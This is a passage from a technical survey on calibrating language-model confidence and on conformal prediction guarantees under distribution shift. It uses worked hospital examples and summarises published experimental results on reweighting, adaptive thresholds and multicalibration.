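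The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which means that the weights were nearly equal. This does not show that the calibration set resembles deployment, because weights can be equal either when the two sets have the same distribution or when every calibration question is equally irrelevant.

An operator can distinguish these cases by the average weight before rescaling. If the weights are exact density ratios, their average equals the share of deployment inputs that are of a kind found in the calibration set. It is 1 if the calibration set includes every kind of deployment input, and 0.1 if nine tenths of deployment inputs are of new kinds. Rescaling the weights to average 1 erases this information, so the operator should check the average first.

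Afrin and Shihab conclude only that the domains do not overlap in this representation. That is plausible for tasks as different as mathematics and code, but the classifier is weak evidence for it. They trained it on only 24 calibration questions and 16 deployment questions, far fewer than the number of possible word features, and did not use cross-fitting. Such a classifier can separate almost any two small sets of texts it was trained on, even if both come from the same source.

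Afrin and Shihab instead assumed label shift. They used the scores from the new domain to estimate its share of correct answers, then adjusted the probabilities to match. This improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 under an artificial label shift, but on transfers between real domains it made the average Brier score 0.023 worse than no calibration.

### Choosing what the classifier sees

Overlap depends on how the operator represents the inputs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes estimating density ratios from raw prompts as infeasible. Embeddings make estimation easier, but they typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and the estimated ratios can still become extremely unequal after a large shift.

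A coarser representation, such as the topic and length of each question, makes overlap more likely. But weighting then works only if answers with the same representation and score are as likely to be correct in deployment as in the calibration set. Suppose the hospital records only the topic, and the questions within each topic become harder while the mix of topics stays the same. Every weight is then 1, so the calibrator still assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time.

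A finer representation can remove the overlap between the two sites by including a detail that has no effect on correctness, such as their different names for paracetamol. Ignoring the name would restore overlap without losing anything relevant. The ideal representation keeps the score and whatever else helps predict correctness, and drops the rest. The score and r(x), the true chance of being correct, would be enough, but the hospital doesn't know r(x), which is why it needs a calibrator.

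Training features to make the two sets indistinguishable, as Park and colleagues do, creates the same problem in a different form. If the deployment questions are harder, features that hide every difference between the sets must also hide the difference in difficulty. All the weights are then 1, so weighting has no effect. Pampari and Ermon note that such features reduce the difference between the distributions but never remove it completely.

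Theoretical results also support using a coarse representation chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues study how to certify that a system answers at least a given share of deployment questions while keeping its error rate below a limit. They prove that if the density ratios are bounded but otherwise unknown, no procedure can certify this for every possible shift, even with unlimited data. Certification becomes possible if the shift changes only the proportions of a fixed list of groups. The operator then needs to estimate only one weight per group, but the certification is valid only if nothing else has changed.

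### Weighting free-form answers

When the model or its settings change, both the prompts and the answers need weights. The ratio π_Q(a|q)/π_P(a|q) for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.02.

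Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested such weights on open-ended answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used one configuration's answers to estimate the average quality of others. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the data to above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing.

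The old configuration had rarely written the kinds of answer that the new ones typically gave, and smoothing the weights could not change that. Suppose 90% of new answers belong to a kind that makes up a share β of the n old answers. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error of the weighted estimate is then at least

$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of quality for any answer of that kind. If each such answer has a 50% chance of being correct, σ is 0.5. With 400 old answers and β = 0.01, the standard error is at least 22 percentage points, however equal the weights look. In their experiments, β was between 0.19 and 0.49 for configurations that differed meaningfully, and they recommend at least 0.70.

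Generating new answers with each configuration and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked the configurations correctly 94% of the time. This study estimated average quality rather than fitting a confidence calibrator, but the overlap problem is the same. A hospital that changes its model would therefore do better to run the new model on its old questions and grade those answers. It would still need weights for any change in the questions, but not in the answers.

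The most encouraging result for free-form answers comes from *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), whose method removes doubtful claims from long medical answers. The experiment put easier questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set. Weights based on a few coarse features (prompt length, answer length and summaries of a factuality score) brought the success rate within groups of answers closer to its target. However, the test favoured these weights, because the same kind of factuality score had determined which questions counted as hard. The method is also conformal, so the weights adjusted a threshold rather than a probability.

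For ordinary calibrators, the closest test of reweighting is still Afrin and Shihab's, which included free-form answers such as summaries and found no benefit. A fairer test would use deployment inputs that overlap substantially with the calibration set, such as when hospital staff begin asking a higher proportion of hard questions, and a representation that captures difficulty.

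## Conformal guarantees under shift

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a probability, and guarantees a success rate over many questions. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but like a calibrator it can fail when the mix of questions changes. An operator can then try to restore it by weighting the calibration examples or by using feedback on past answers.

### From calibration questions to a threshold

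The most common version is split conformal prediction, which sets its threshold on data that played no part in training the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the general procedure. For a finished language model it has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits a prompt. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
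2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of n calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, α is the error rate that the operator will tolerate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the hospital wants 80% coverage (α = 0.2) and has nine calibration questions, whose correct answers score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 0.60, and the software returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.4. If the model gives G12C a probability of 0.55, G12D 0.42 and G12V 0.03, the set contains G12C and G12D.

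If the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The set contains the correct answer whenever that score is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the software would have to return every possible answer. The method needs at least 19 calibration questions before it can exclude any answer at 95% coverage. Any nonconformity score gives the promised coverage, but a poor one produces large prediction sets.

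With free text, the software can't list every possible answer. It can sample several, but if the correct one is not in the sample, no threshold will add it.

### Coverage and probability

Coverage is an average over all questions, whereas calibration describes the answers at each reported probability. In the example where three quarters of the questions are easy and one quarter are hard, a threshold might cover the correct answer for 98% of easy questions and 66% of hard ones, for an average of 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of using one threshold for all questions and proposes a method whose guarantees depend on features of the prompt.

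A guarantee can hold on average while a particular set is certain to miss the correct answer. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, a cutoff of 0.4 leaves an empty set, even though 80% of all sets contain the correct answer for their input. When a set contains both G12C and G12D, the guarantee does not provide a separate probability for either. The hospital therefore still needs a calibrator to apply its rule of showing an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct.

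The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. Lou and Luo point out that any single set may give a threshold whose error rate in deployment exceeds α. The standard deviation of true coverage across calibration sets is 12 percentage points with nine questions and an 80% target, and 1.5 points with 400 questions and a 90% target.

### Deleting claims from long answers

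Removing doubtful claims from a long answer can make it less likely to contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, connect this to conformal prediction by treating a text as the set of all statements that entail it. Deleting a claim makes the text less specific, which enlarges the set. The text is correct if the truth lies in the set, and conformal prediction controls the probability that it does.

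A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring function rates how likely each claim is to be true. For each calibration answer, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The final threshold is the k-th smallest of these thresholds, with k as before. In deployment, the software deletes claims that score at or below the final threshold and joins the rest into a new text.

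Suppose nine calibration answers have the values 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.41, 0.50, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.88, where 0 means the answer had no false claims. For an 80% target, the threshold is again the eighth value, 0.70. The table applies this threshold to a new answer about sotorasib.

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib is a cancer drug | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Patients take it as a tablet | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
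| It targets KRAS G12D | 0.66 | No | No |
| Doctors use it for some lung cancers | 0.58 | Yes | No |

The method guarantees that at least 80% of shortened answers contain no false claims, which is stricter than guaranteeing that 80% of claims are true. It succeeds here, but it also deletes a true claim, and the remaining text no longer answers a question about the drug's target.

One badly scored false claim determines the value for a whole calibration answer, which can make the threshold very strict. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* illustrates this with a comparison of the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam in which two of the 21 claims are false. Mohri and Hashimoto's method had to delete many of the true claims to meet the coverage target.

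The paper's own method sorts claims from most to least likely to be true, using estimated probabilities, and keeps them while the product of those probabilities stays above a threshold. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. Calibrating the threshold preserves the coverage guarantee when the estimates are wrong, but the method keeps fewer true claims when the estimates are worse.

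Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the answer. They can also let the tolerated error rate vary from answer to answer. This keeps more text, but a hospital that has promised a fixed error rate could no longer keep its promise for every kind of question.

### How shift breaks the guarantee

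The counting argument requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. If hard questions become more common, the new score ranks near the top more often than it would under exchangeability. If coverage is 98% on easy questions and 66% on hard ones, a shift from three quarters easy questions to one quarter lowers overall coverage from 90% to 74%. If all questions became easy, coverage would rise to 98%, and the sets would be larger than necessary.

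In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the loss of coverage when predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, a task that involved no language model. The target coverage was 90%. Averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data, coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour some inputs. The wing sections themselves were unchanged, so this is a pure covariate shift. Doula and Mühlhäuser showed that software changes, specifically to temperature and quantisation, can cause a similar loss.

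A shift does not reduce coverage if the correct answer's score stays at or below the threshold as often as before. Opoku and Banahene found such a case when they ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions from four broad subject areas. The correct answer's median score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across the areas, but its 90th percentile stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. A threshold set on early questions to give 90% coverage therefore still averaged 90% as the subjects changed.

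That coverage was of little use, because a set built with the average threshold of 0.964 would include every option with a probability above about 4%. A model that is often wrong in every subject can have stable coverage because its threshold excludes almost no options.

### GPT-4's threshold on another model's claims

An operator who wants to filter claims but has no labels might borrow a threshold from published data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using answers that Qwen3-4B wrote from reference material (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The tasks were short biographies, competition mathematics and questions from a search engine. Qwen3-4B was also one of the scorers.

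They set one threshold on 50 human-labelled examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4, and another on Qwen3-4B's answers to 50 held-out queries. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of filtered answers without a false claim could fall below the target. The shortfall was largest at strict targets and was considerable on mathematics.

Strict targets are probably the most fragile because they depend on very few examples. With 50 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest value in the set. If Qwen3-4B makes false claims that score slightly higher than GPT-4's worst ones, the calibration set contains no evidence of it. Even without shift, true coverage at this target would have a standard deviation of almost 3 percentage points across calibration sets of this size. But the comparison set was equally small, so chance alone is a poor explanation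 for the large drop on mathematics.

Part of the drop could come from differences in grading. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label claims in their own experiments. They checked its labels against human ones, but some difference in standards may remain.

The scorers that seemed robust to the shift used small models trained to judge whether the reference text supports a claim. But they kept far fewer true claims with the borrowed threshold, and their apparent robustness did not hold consistently when Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M wrote and scored the answers.

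Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. On biographies, the success rate fell sharply as the share of replaced claims rose from 10% to 50%. With 25% replaced, adding too few false claims to the calibration answers left the success rate far below target. Adding enough restored it, but made the threshold so strict that it removed every claim from many more answers.

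The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains nothing false. If 90% of filtered answers are free of false claims but 40% are empty, only 50 of every 60 non-empty answers (83%) are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore separately report the success rate among non-empty answers and how often the remaining text is enough to answer the question. A hospital should do the same, because after a shift the overall success rate can stay on target while the software deletes nearly everything.

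### Planning for a shift or estimating it

Cherian and colleagues' varying threshold offers some protection against shifts chosen in advance. The operator picks a class of functions of the input. For every function f in the class that is never negative, the coverage guarantee still holds if inputs in deployment occur with frequency

$$Q(x)=\frac{f(x)\,P(x)}{E_P[f(X)]}.$$

If the class contains every function that takes one value on easy questions and another on hard ones, the guarantee holds for any mix of easy and hard questions, without data from deployment. But the operator has to name the relevant features beforehand, which Lin and colleagues consider infeasible for free-form prompts. A hospital that prepared only for changes in difficulty would have no such guarantee if the drugs or the writing style changed.

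Tibshirani and colleagues instead assume that the density ratio w(x) is known. Write V₁ to Vₙ for the nonconformity scores of the correct answers in the calibration set. For a new prompt x, each calibration score receives the weight

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

and the threshold is

$$t(x)=\min\Big\{t:\sum_{i:\,V_i\le t}p_i(x)\ge 1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

The weights of the calibration scores add up to less than 1. The remainder, w(x) divided by the same denominator, is the weight of the new prompt, whose unknown score the method treats as infinite. If the calibration weights add up to less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer.

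Suppose in the first example, with nine questions and an 80% target, the questions with scores of 0.60 and 0.90 were hard and the other seven easy. With weights of 3 for hard questions and 1/3 for easy ones, the threshold for a new easy question rises from 0.60 to 0.90. For a new hard question, the calibration weights add up to only 0.735, so the software must return every answer. Two hard examples are too few to support an 80% guarantee when most new questions are hard.

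Under covariate shift with overlap, this method restores the guarantee exactly, and the ratios only need to be correct up to a constant factor. On the wing sections, using the true weights raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. The results varied more between random splits because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

In practice the operator has to estimate the ratios. Lou and Luo bound the damage from errors in them. Apart from sampling error, the error rate in deployment exceeds α by at most

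$$\Delta_w\,\Delta_s+\Delta_{\text{shift}}.$$

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error in the weights, Δ_s is half the largest difference in error rate between any two inputs at the same threshold, and Δ_shift accounts for conditional shift. Errors in the weights therefore matter only to the extent that some inputs are harder to cover than others.

The example with easy and hard questions reaches this bound. Leaving all weights at 1 when they should be 1/3 and 3 gives Δ_w = 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The error rates are 2% and 34%, so Δ_s is 0.16, provided that no other threshold has a larger gap. The product is 16 points, which equals the drop in coverage from 90% to 74%. A nonconformity score that made both kinds of question equally easy to cover would remove the problem without weights.

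More calibration data cannot replace correct weights. In Lou and Luo's experiments, a method that ignored the shift missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because its threshold converged to the wrong value.

### A test on 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues adapted the weighted method to language models in Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), which they presented at ICML in 2026. DS-CP estimates density ratios by using a classifier on prompt embeddings, as in the previous section. Its main change is to the weight of the new prompt.

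The new prompt's weight can be too large relative to the calibration data. Suppose 400 calibration prompts have weights that total 400, the largest of which is 3, and a new prompt has an estimated weight of 100. The new prompt then holds 100/500, or 20%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% that a 90% target allows, so the threshold becomes infinite and the software returns every answer. DS-CP replaces the new prompt's weight with a fixed value λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. With λ = 3, the share falls to 3/403, less than 1%, and the threshold stays finite.

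All deployment prompts in a batch now share one threshold, which takes less compute. But a prompt unlike anything in the calibration set no longer gets a larger prediction set than the others, although it may need one most.

The method still becomes conservative when the calibration data are of little use. Lin and colleagues prove that with the default λ, λ's share of the weight lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. For a 90% target, the method must therefore return every answer if n_eff is below 9, and never has to if n_eff is above 81.

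Fixing λ gives up the exact guarantee. Let πᵢ be the final weight of calibration prompt i, Zᵢ its embedding, and Z the embedding of the new prompt. If scores depend only on their own prompt's embedding and are otherwise independent, then

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\big[\pi_i\,d(Z_i,Z)\big].$$

The distance d(Zᵢ, Z) compares how the correct answer's score is distributed for the two prompts. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the weighted average distance is 0.05, the bound for a 90% target is 80%.

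An operator can't compute this bound, because the score distributions in deployment depend on unknown correct answers. The bound is also pessimistic, since easy and hard prompts have different score distributions, which can put it well below 90% even without any shift. It is useful because it shows that the method relies on prompts with similar embeddings having similar scores.

Lin and colleagues used a version of MMLU with six options per question and 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, in all 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models and a target of 90%. The table summarises the comparison.

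| | Standard conformal prediction | DS-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Median coverage over the subject pairs | Below 90% for several models | Higher than standard for every model |
| Pairs below 90% | Some fell well below it, for every model | Substantially fewer and milder shortfalls |
| Average set size | Smaller | Generally larger, by a modest amount |

DS-CP raised coverage most where standard conformal prediction had the lowest coverage, and barely changed it where it was already adequate. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that DS-CP corrects the shift rather than enlarging every set. But loosening one threshold for all pairs could produce a similar pattern, since coverage already near 100% has little room to rise. A stronger test would compare DS-CP with standard conformal prediction at a higher coverage target, chosen so that both return equally large sets.

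The choice of λ controls the tradeoff between coverage and set size. Values below the default gave too little coverage on some pairs with large shifts, while values above it made the sets grow quickly and hardly improved coverage. Results were similar across three embedding models and three types of classifier, so the method does not seem to depend on a particular choice of either.

All these questions were multiple-choice, so set size and coverage were easy to measure. Lin and colleagues state that open-ended generation would need new scores and new ways to evaluate the sets. The models were also fairly old, including Llama 2 and Falcon. The method needs a batch of deployment prompts before it can set a threshold.

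*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), which also uses a classifier to recognise the source of new data, reports a smaller result on a language task. The task was to detect a target share of hallucinations under various mixes of data. Standard conformal prediction came close to the target on average, but its results varied more across mixes than those of the adapted method. Although the averages were similar, the lower variation is a practical gain because an operator faces one particular mix.

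### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

With feedback, an operator can correct the threshold without estimating how the prompts have changed. Gibbs and Candès introduced the standard rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It replaces the fixed error level α with a running level αₜ and updates it after every answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

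Here errₜ is 1 if the set at step t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018, which makes the next set larger. A success raises the level by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss.

For any sequence of T questions, Opoku and Banahene show that the rule satisfies

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

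With the same α and γ, the average error rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 answers and within 0.5 points after 10,000. This bound assumes neither exchangeability nor covariate shift, so it holds even if correct answers change over time, as after an election.

The rule gets this strength from labels, so after every answer someone must establish whether the set contained the correct one, or whether every remaining claim was true. This is realistic for code that a program can test, but if a hospital pharmacist already checks every answer, there is little need for a threshold. The pharmacist could instead check a random one in 20 answers and update the threshold only then. After 10,000 answers, this would give 500 updates, and the bound for the checked answers would still be 9 points wide.

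A correct long-run average can hide long bad periods. If 5% of the first 900 answers are wrong and 55% of the next 100 are, the average over all 1,000 is exactly 10%. Even a useless procedure can satisfy the guarantee, such as returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. For a stretch of K answers from step a to step b, adding up the updates gives

$$\text{error rate in the stretch}=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_a-\alpha_{b+1}}{K\gamma}.$$

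An error rate of 20% over 120 answers, twice the target, therefore corresponds to a fall of 0.24 in the running level, which the long-run guarantee does not prevent.

Opoku and Banahene measured such periods while testing their own method, PromptShift-CRC. It combines the update with weights that favour past prompts similar to the current one, and relies more on recent prompts when nothing similar is available. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. The researchers arranged the prompts in blocks by prompt toxicity. A continuation counted as a violation if it was more toxic than the current threshold, and the target violation rate was 10%. The table gives averages over 24 orders of the blocks.

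| Method | Violations overall | In the 150 steps after a shift | In the worst 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 13.3% | 14.4% | 39.0% |
| Threshold from recent answers, no update | 9.9% | 11.4% | 29.7% |
| Update with a short window of recent answers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 10.0% | 9.5% | 20.4% |
| DtACI (combines several step sizes) | 9.4% | 9.7% | 21.7% |

The threshold from recent answers had an almost perfect average violation rate, but the rate reached nearly 30% in its worst stretch. Some of this is chance, since the worst of many stretches will look bad even without shift. When the prompts came in random order, which removes the shift, the same method had 22% violations in its worst stretch. By that standard, the methods with the update had no clear bad periods, while the fixed threshold had a severe one.

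The weights contributed almost nothing. On artificial data with stronger shifts, removing the update from PromptShift-CRC raised the post-shift violation rate from 9.0% to 21.4%, while a plain update with a short window had a rate of 8.8%. Opoku and Banahene also ran tests designed to favour the weights, using sharper similarity measures and recurring topics, and found no consistent gain.

Their explanation is that embeddings group prompts by topic, while the risk of a bad output depends only weakly on topic. This could also be a problem for DS-CP, which relies on prompts with similar embeddings having similar scores. A new prompt's distance from past ones was also a poor predictor of violations. On the toxicity data, the most distant prompts had fewer violations than the rest. These experiments used small models, and one of the main risks they measured was toxicity rather than error, so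 the weights might work better in other settings.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls false claims in a changing stream of prompts, using weights based on density ratios that it re-estimates as new prompts arrive. Like other reweighting methods, it needs no new labels but must assume covariate shift. In theory, its gap from the target approaches zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration samples grow. Hu and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on medical answers, WikiData questions and WildChat+, a new collection of user-written prompts with real shifts.

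CoFact thus addresses open-ended text more directly than DS-CP does. But if the model's facts go out of date while the prompts stay the same, the ratios stay at 1 and the threshold does not change. The Gibbs and Candès update would respond after the first few misses if someone identified them.

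## Calibrating on many groups before deployment

Reweighting requires a sample of deployment prompts, and updating a threshold requires feedback on past answers. The hospital has neither before launch, but it can still prepare for a change in the mix of questions by making the calibrator correct within many groups of inputs. The calibrator then stays correct whichever of those groups become more common.

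### Calibration within every group

Most calibrators discussed so far receive only the score. Here the reported probability, f(X), can also depend on which groups the input belongs to. The calibrator is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group G in the collection and every reported probability p,

$$P\big(Y=1\mid f(X)=p,\;X\in G\big)=p.$$

Ordinary calibration is the special case of one group containing every input. The groups may overlap, since one question can be about cancer, involve a dose, and be hard to answer.

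Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe an algorithm that corrects an existing score until it is approximately multicalibrated:

1. Round every reported probability to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each combination of group and grid value, compute the gap between accuracy and reported probability.
3. Find the combination with the largest product of its share of all answers and its squared gap. Shift the probabilities of those answers by the gap, and round again.
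4. Repeat until, for every group, these products add up to no more than a tolerance ε.

Suppose the calibration set consists of the 1,000 answers with a score of 0.8 from the earlier example. Of these, 750 are easy, of which 90% are correct, and 250 are hard, of which 50% are correct. The product is 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225 for the hard answers and 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.0075 for the easy ones. The algorithm therefore lowers the scores of the hard answers to 0.5 first and then, if the tolerance is small enough, raises those of the easy ones to 0.9. The first adjustment reduces the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375, and the second reduces it to 0.13. The total reduction of 0.03 equals the grouping loss computed earlier.

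When three quarters of the answers are hard, those reported at 0.9 are still right 90% of the time and those reported at 0.5 are right 50% of the time. The old calibrator would report 0.8 for every answer, although only 60% are correct.

If groups overlap, correcting one can make another less calibrated, so the algorithm may have to return to a group several times. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, apart from small rounding effects. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/ε² rounds.

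The protection extends to overlapping groups. Suppose the density ratio is a weighted sum over groups, w(x) = Σ λ_G 1[x ∈ G], where 1[x ∈ G] is 1 if x belongs to G and 0 otherwise. Then, among answers reported at p,

$$E_P\big[w(X)(Y-p)\mid f(X)=p\big]=\sum_G\lambda_G\,E_P\big[\mathbf 1[X\in G]\,(Y-p)\mid f(X)=p\big]=0.$$

Each term is zero because the calibrator is correct within each group. So under covariate shift with overlap, answers reported at confidence p are also correct with probability p in deployment. The hospital doesn't need the numbers λ_G, which it would have to estimate if it used reweighting.

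### Universal adaptability

Multicalibration was developed in algorithmic fairness research to stop predictions from being systematically wrong for particular groups of people. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that multicalibration also prepares a predictor for populations it has not seen.

They replace groups with a class C of functions of the input, each a possible density ratio. Their condition is that, for every function c in the class,

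$$\Big|E_P\big[c(X)\,(Y-f(X))\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the true ratio w differs from some c in the class by Δ on average, so that E_P|w(X) − c(X)| = Δ. The gap between accuracy and average reported probability in deployment is then

$$\big|E_Q[Y-f(X)]\big|=\big|E_P[w(X)(Y-f(X))]\big|\le\varepsilon+\Delta,$$

because replacing w by c changes the average by at most Δ. A predictor is universally adaptable if its error in estimating a new population's average is at most slightly larger than that of the best reweighting in the class. Kim and colleagues prove this with an allowance of ε + Δ. The result is useful only if some function in the class approximates the real shift well.

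Their condition is weaker than multicalibration because it doesn't apply to each reported probability separately. It keeps the average probability close to overall accuracy, but answers reported at 0.9 could still be overconfident if those reported at 0.5 are underconfident. The stronger condition matters for a hospital with a cost threshold. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a theorem under which multicalibration, not only the correct average, carries over to a new distribution. *HappyMap* (2023) had already extended the approach from estimating averages to prediction and uncertainty quantification.

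Kim and colleagues tested the idea on health surveys, predicting whether a person would die within 15 years. They trained on one US survey, in which 27.7% of people died, and estimated the death rate in another, where it was 17.6%. The estimate was off by 2.4 percentage points with standard reweighting, 1.1 with an ordinary model and 0.5 with a multicalibrated version of that model. The multicalibrated version was also more accurate than the ordinary model for most subgroups, but not for people aged 75 and over, where its error was 2.2 points and the ordinary model's was 0.5.

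The choice of functions mattered in another experiment, on voting, in which the researchers created increasingly extreme shifts. Multicalibration based on decision trees, which group people by a series of yes/no splits, worked well when the shift also followed a decision tree but had considerable error when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula. A version based on linear functions had low error overall.

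### Finding groups of questions

Prompts don't come with ready-made groups like the age and sex categories in survey data, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups by clustering the prompts' embeddings or by having a language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires at least high-school knowledge. The groups based on yes/no questions are easier for people to understand and extend, but they require extra model calls for every deployment prompt. The hospital could also group prompts by information it already records, such as the ward that sent the question.

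The basic algorithm overfits because some combinations of group and probability contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore developed a version that corrects larger sets, such as all answers in a group with a reported probability of 0.6 or below. It fits a Platt-like curve to each set instead of applying a constant shift, and stops when the Brier score on held-out data no longer falls.

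They tested it on four language models, starting from P(True) scores. The table gives average Brier scores with groups formed by clustering. Global scaling is a version of Platt scaling that ignores groups.

| Question set | Raw score | Global scaling | Groups, basic algorithm | Groups, improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
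| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Global scaling achieved nearly all of the improvement. The basic grouped algorithm was worse than global scaling on every set, and the improved one was better by at most 0.004. A much simpler method, logistic regression on the score with an added shift for each group, did about as well as the improved algorithm.

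These averages understate how much groups can help when the mix of inputs changes, because a group that is rare in the test data barely affects them. Errors within individual topics are more informative. Across 16 MMLU topics, using annotated groups, the mean squared calibration error averaged 0.091 for the raw score, 0.027 after global scaling and 0.023 with the improved algorithm. The improved algorithm beat global scaling on all 16 topics, but usually by a small margin. On the security topic, where the gain was among the larger ones, the typical error fell from about 19 points to 15, so a service that suddenly received only security questions would still have badly calibrated probabilities.

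### Larger gains in later work

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* found larger gains from local Platt scaling, which clusters the calibration examples by raw score and the embeddings of the input and output, then fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster. A new answer gets the curve of its nearest neighbour's cluster. If that neighbour belongs to no cluster, the method uses either the global curve or the raw score.

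The experiments covered 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The confidence score was the lowest probability of any token in the revised code, and an answer counted as correct if it brought the code closer to the reference version. Averaged over the models, local scaling changed the ECE as follows:

| Task | Global Platt scaling | Local Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs | 0.059 | 0.039 |
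| Repairing security flaws | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Revising code after a reviewer's comment | 0.185 | 0.104 |

The paper attributes the large gain on reviewers' comments to more varied errors within that task. A shift between calibration and test data may also have contributed. The calibration examples came from an older, noisier collection that Gemini 2.5 Pro had filtered, while the test examples came from a manually curated benchmark that the same model had reworded. If this shift did contribute, the gain is some evidence that local calibration helps under a real shift.

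The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the paper reports results for the clustering settings with the best calibration. The gain also varied across models. When correctness on the same task required an exact match, local scaling raised the ECE of DeepSeek-LLM-7B from 0.06 to 0.10.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language-model judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. An algorithm searches the embeddings for groups in which the judge's confidence is miscalibrated, with no groups specified in advance. The tests measured the worst calibration error among groups defined by known biases, such as favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers from the judge's own model family.

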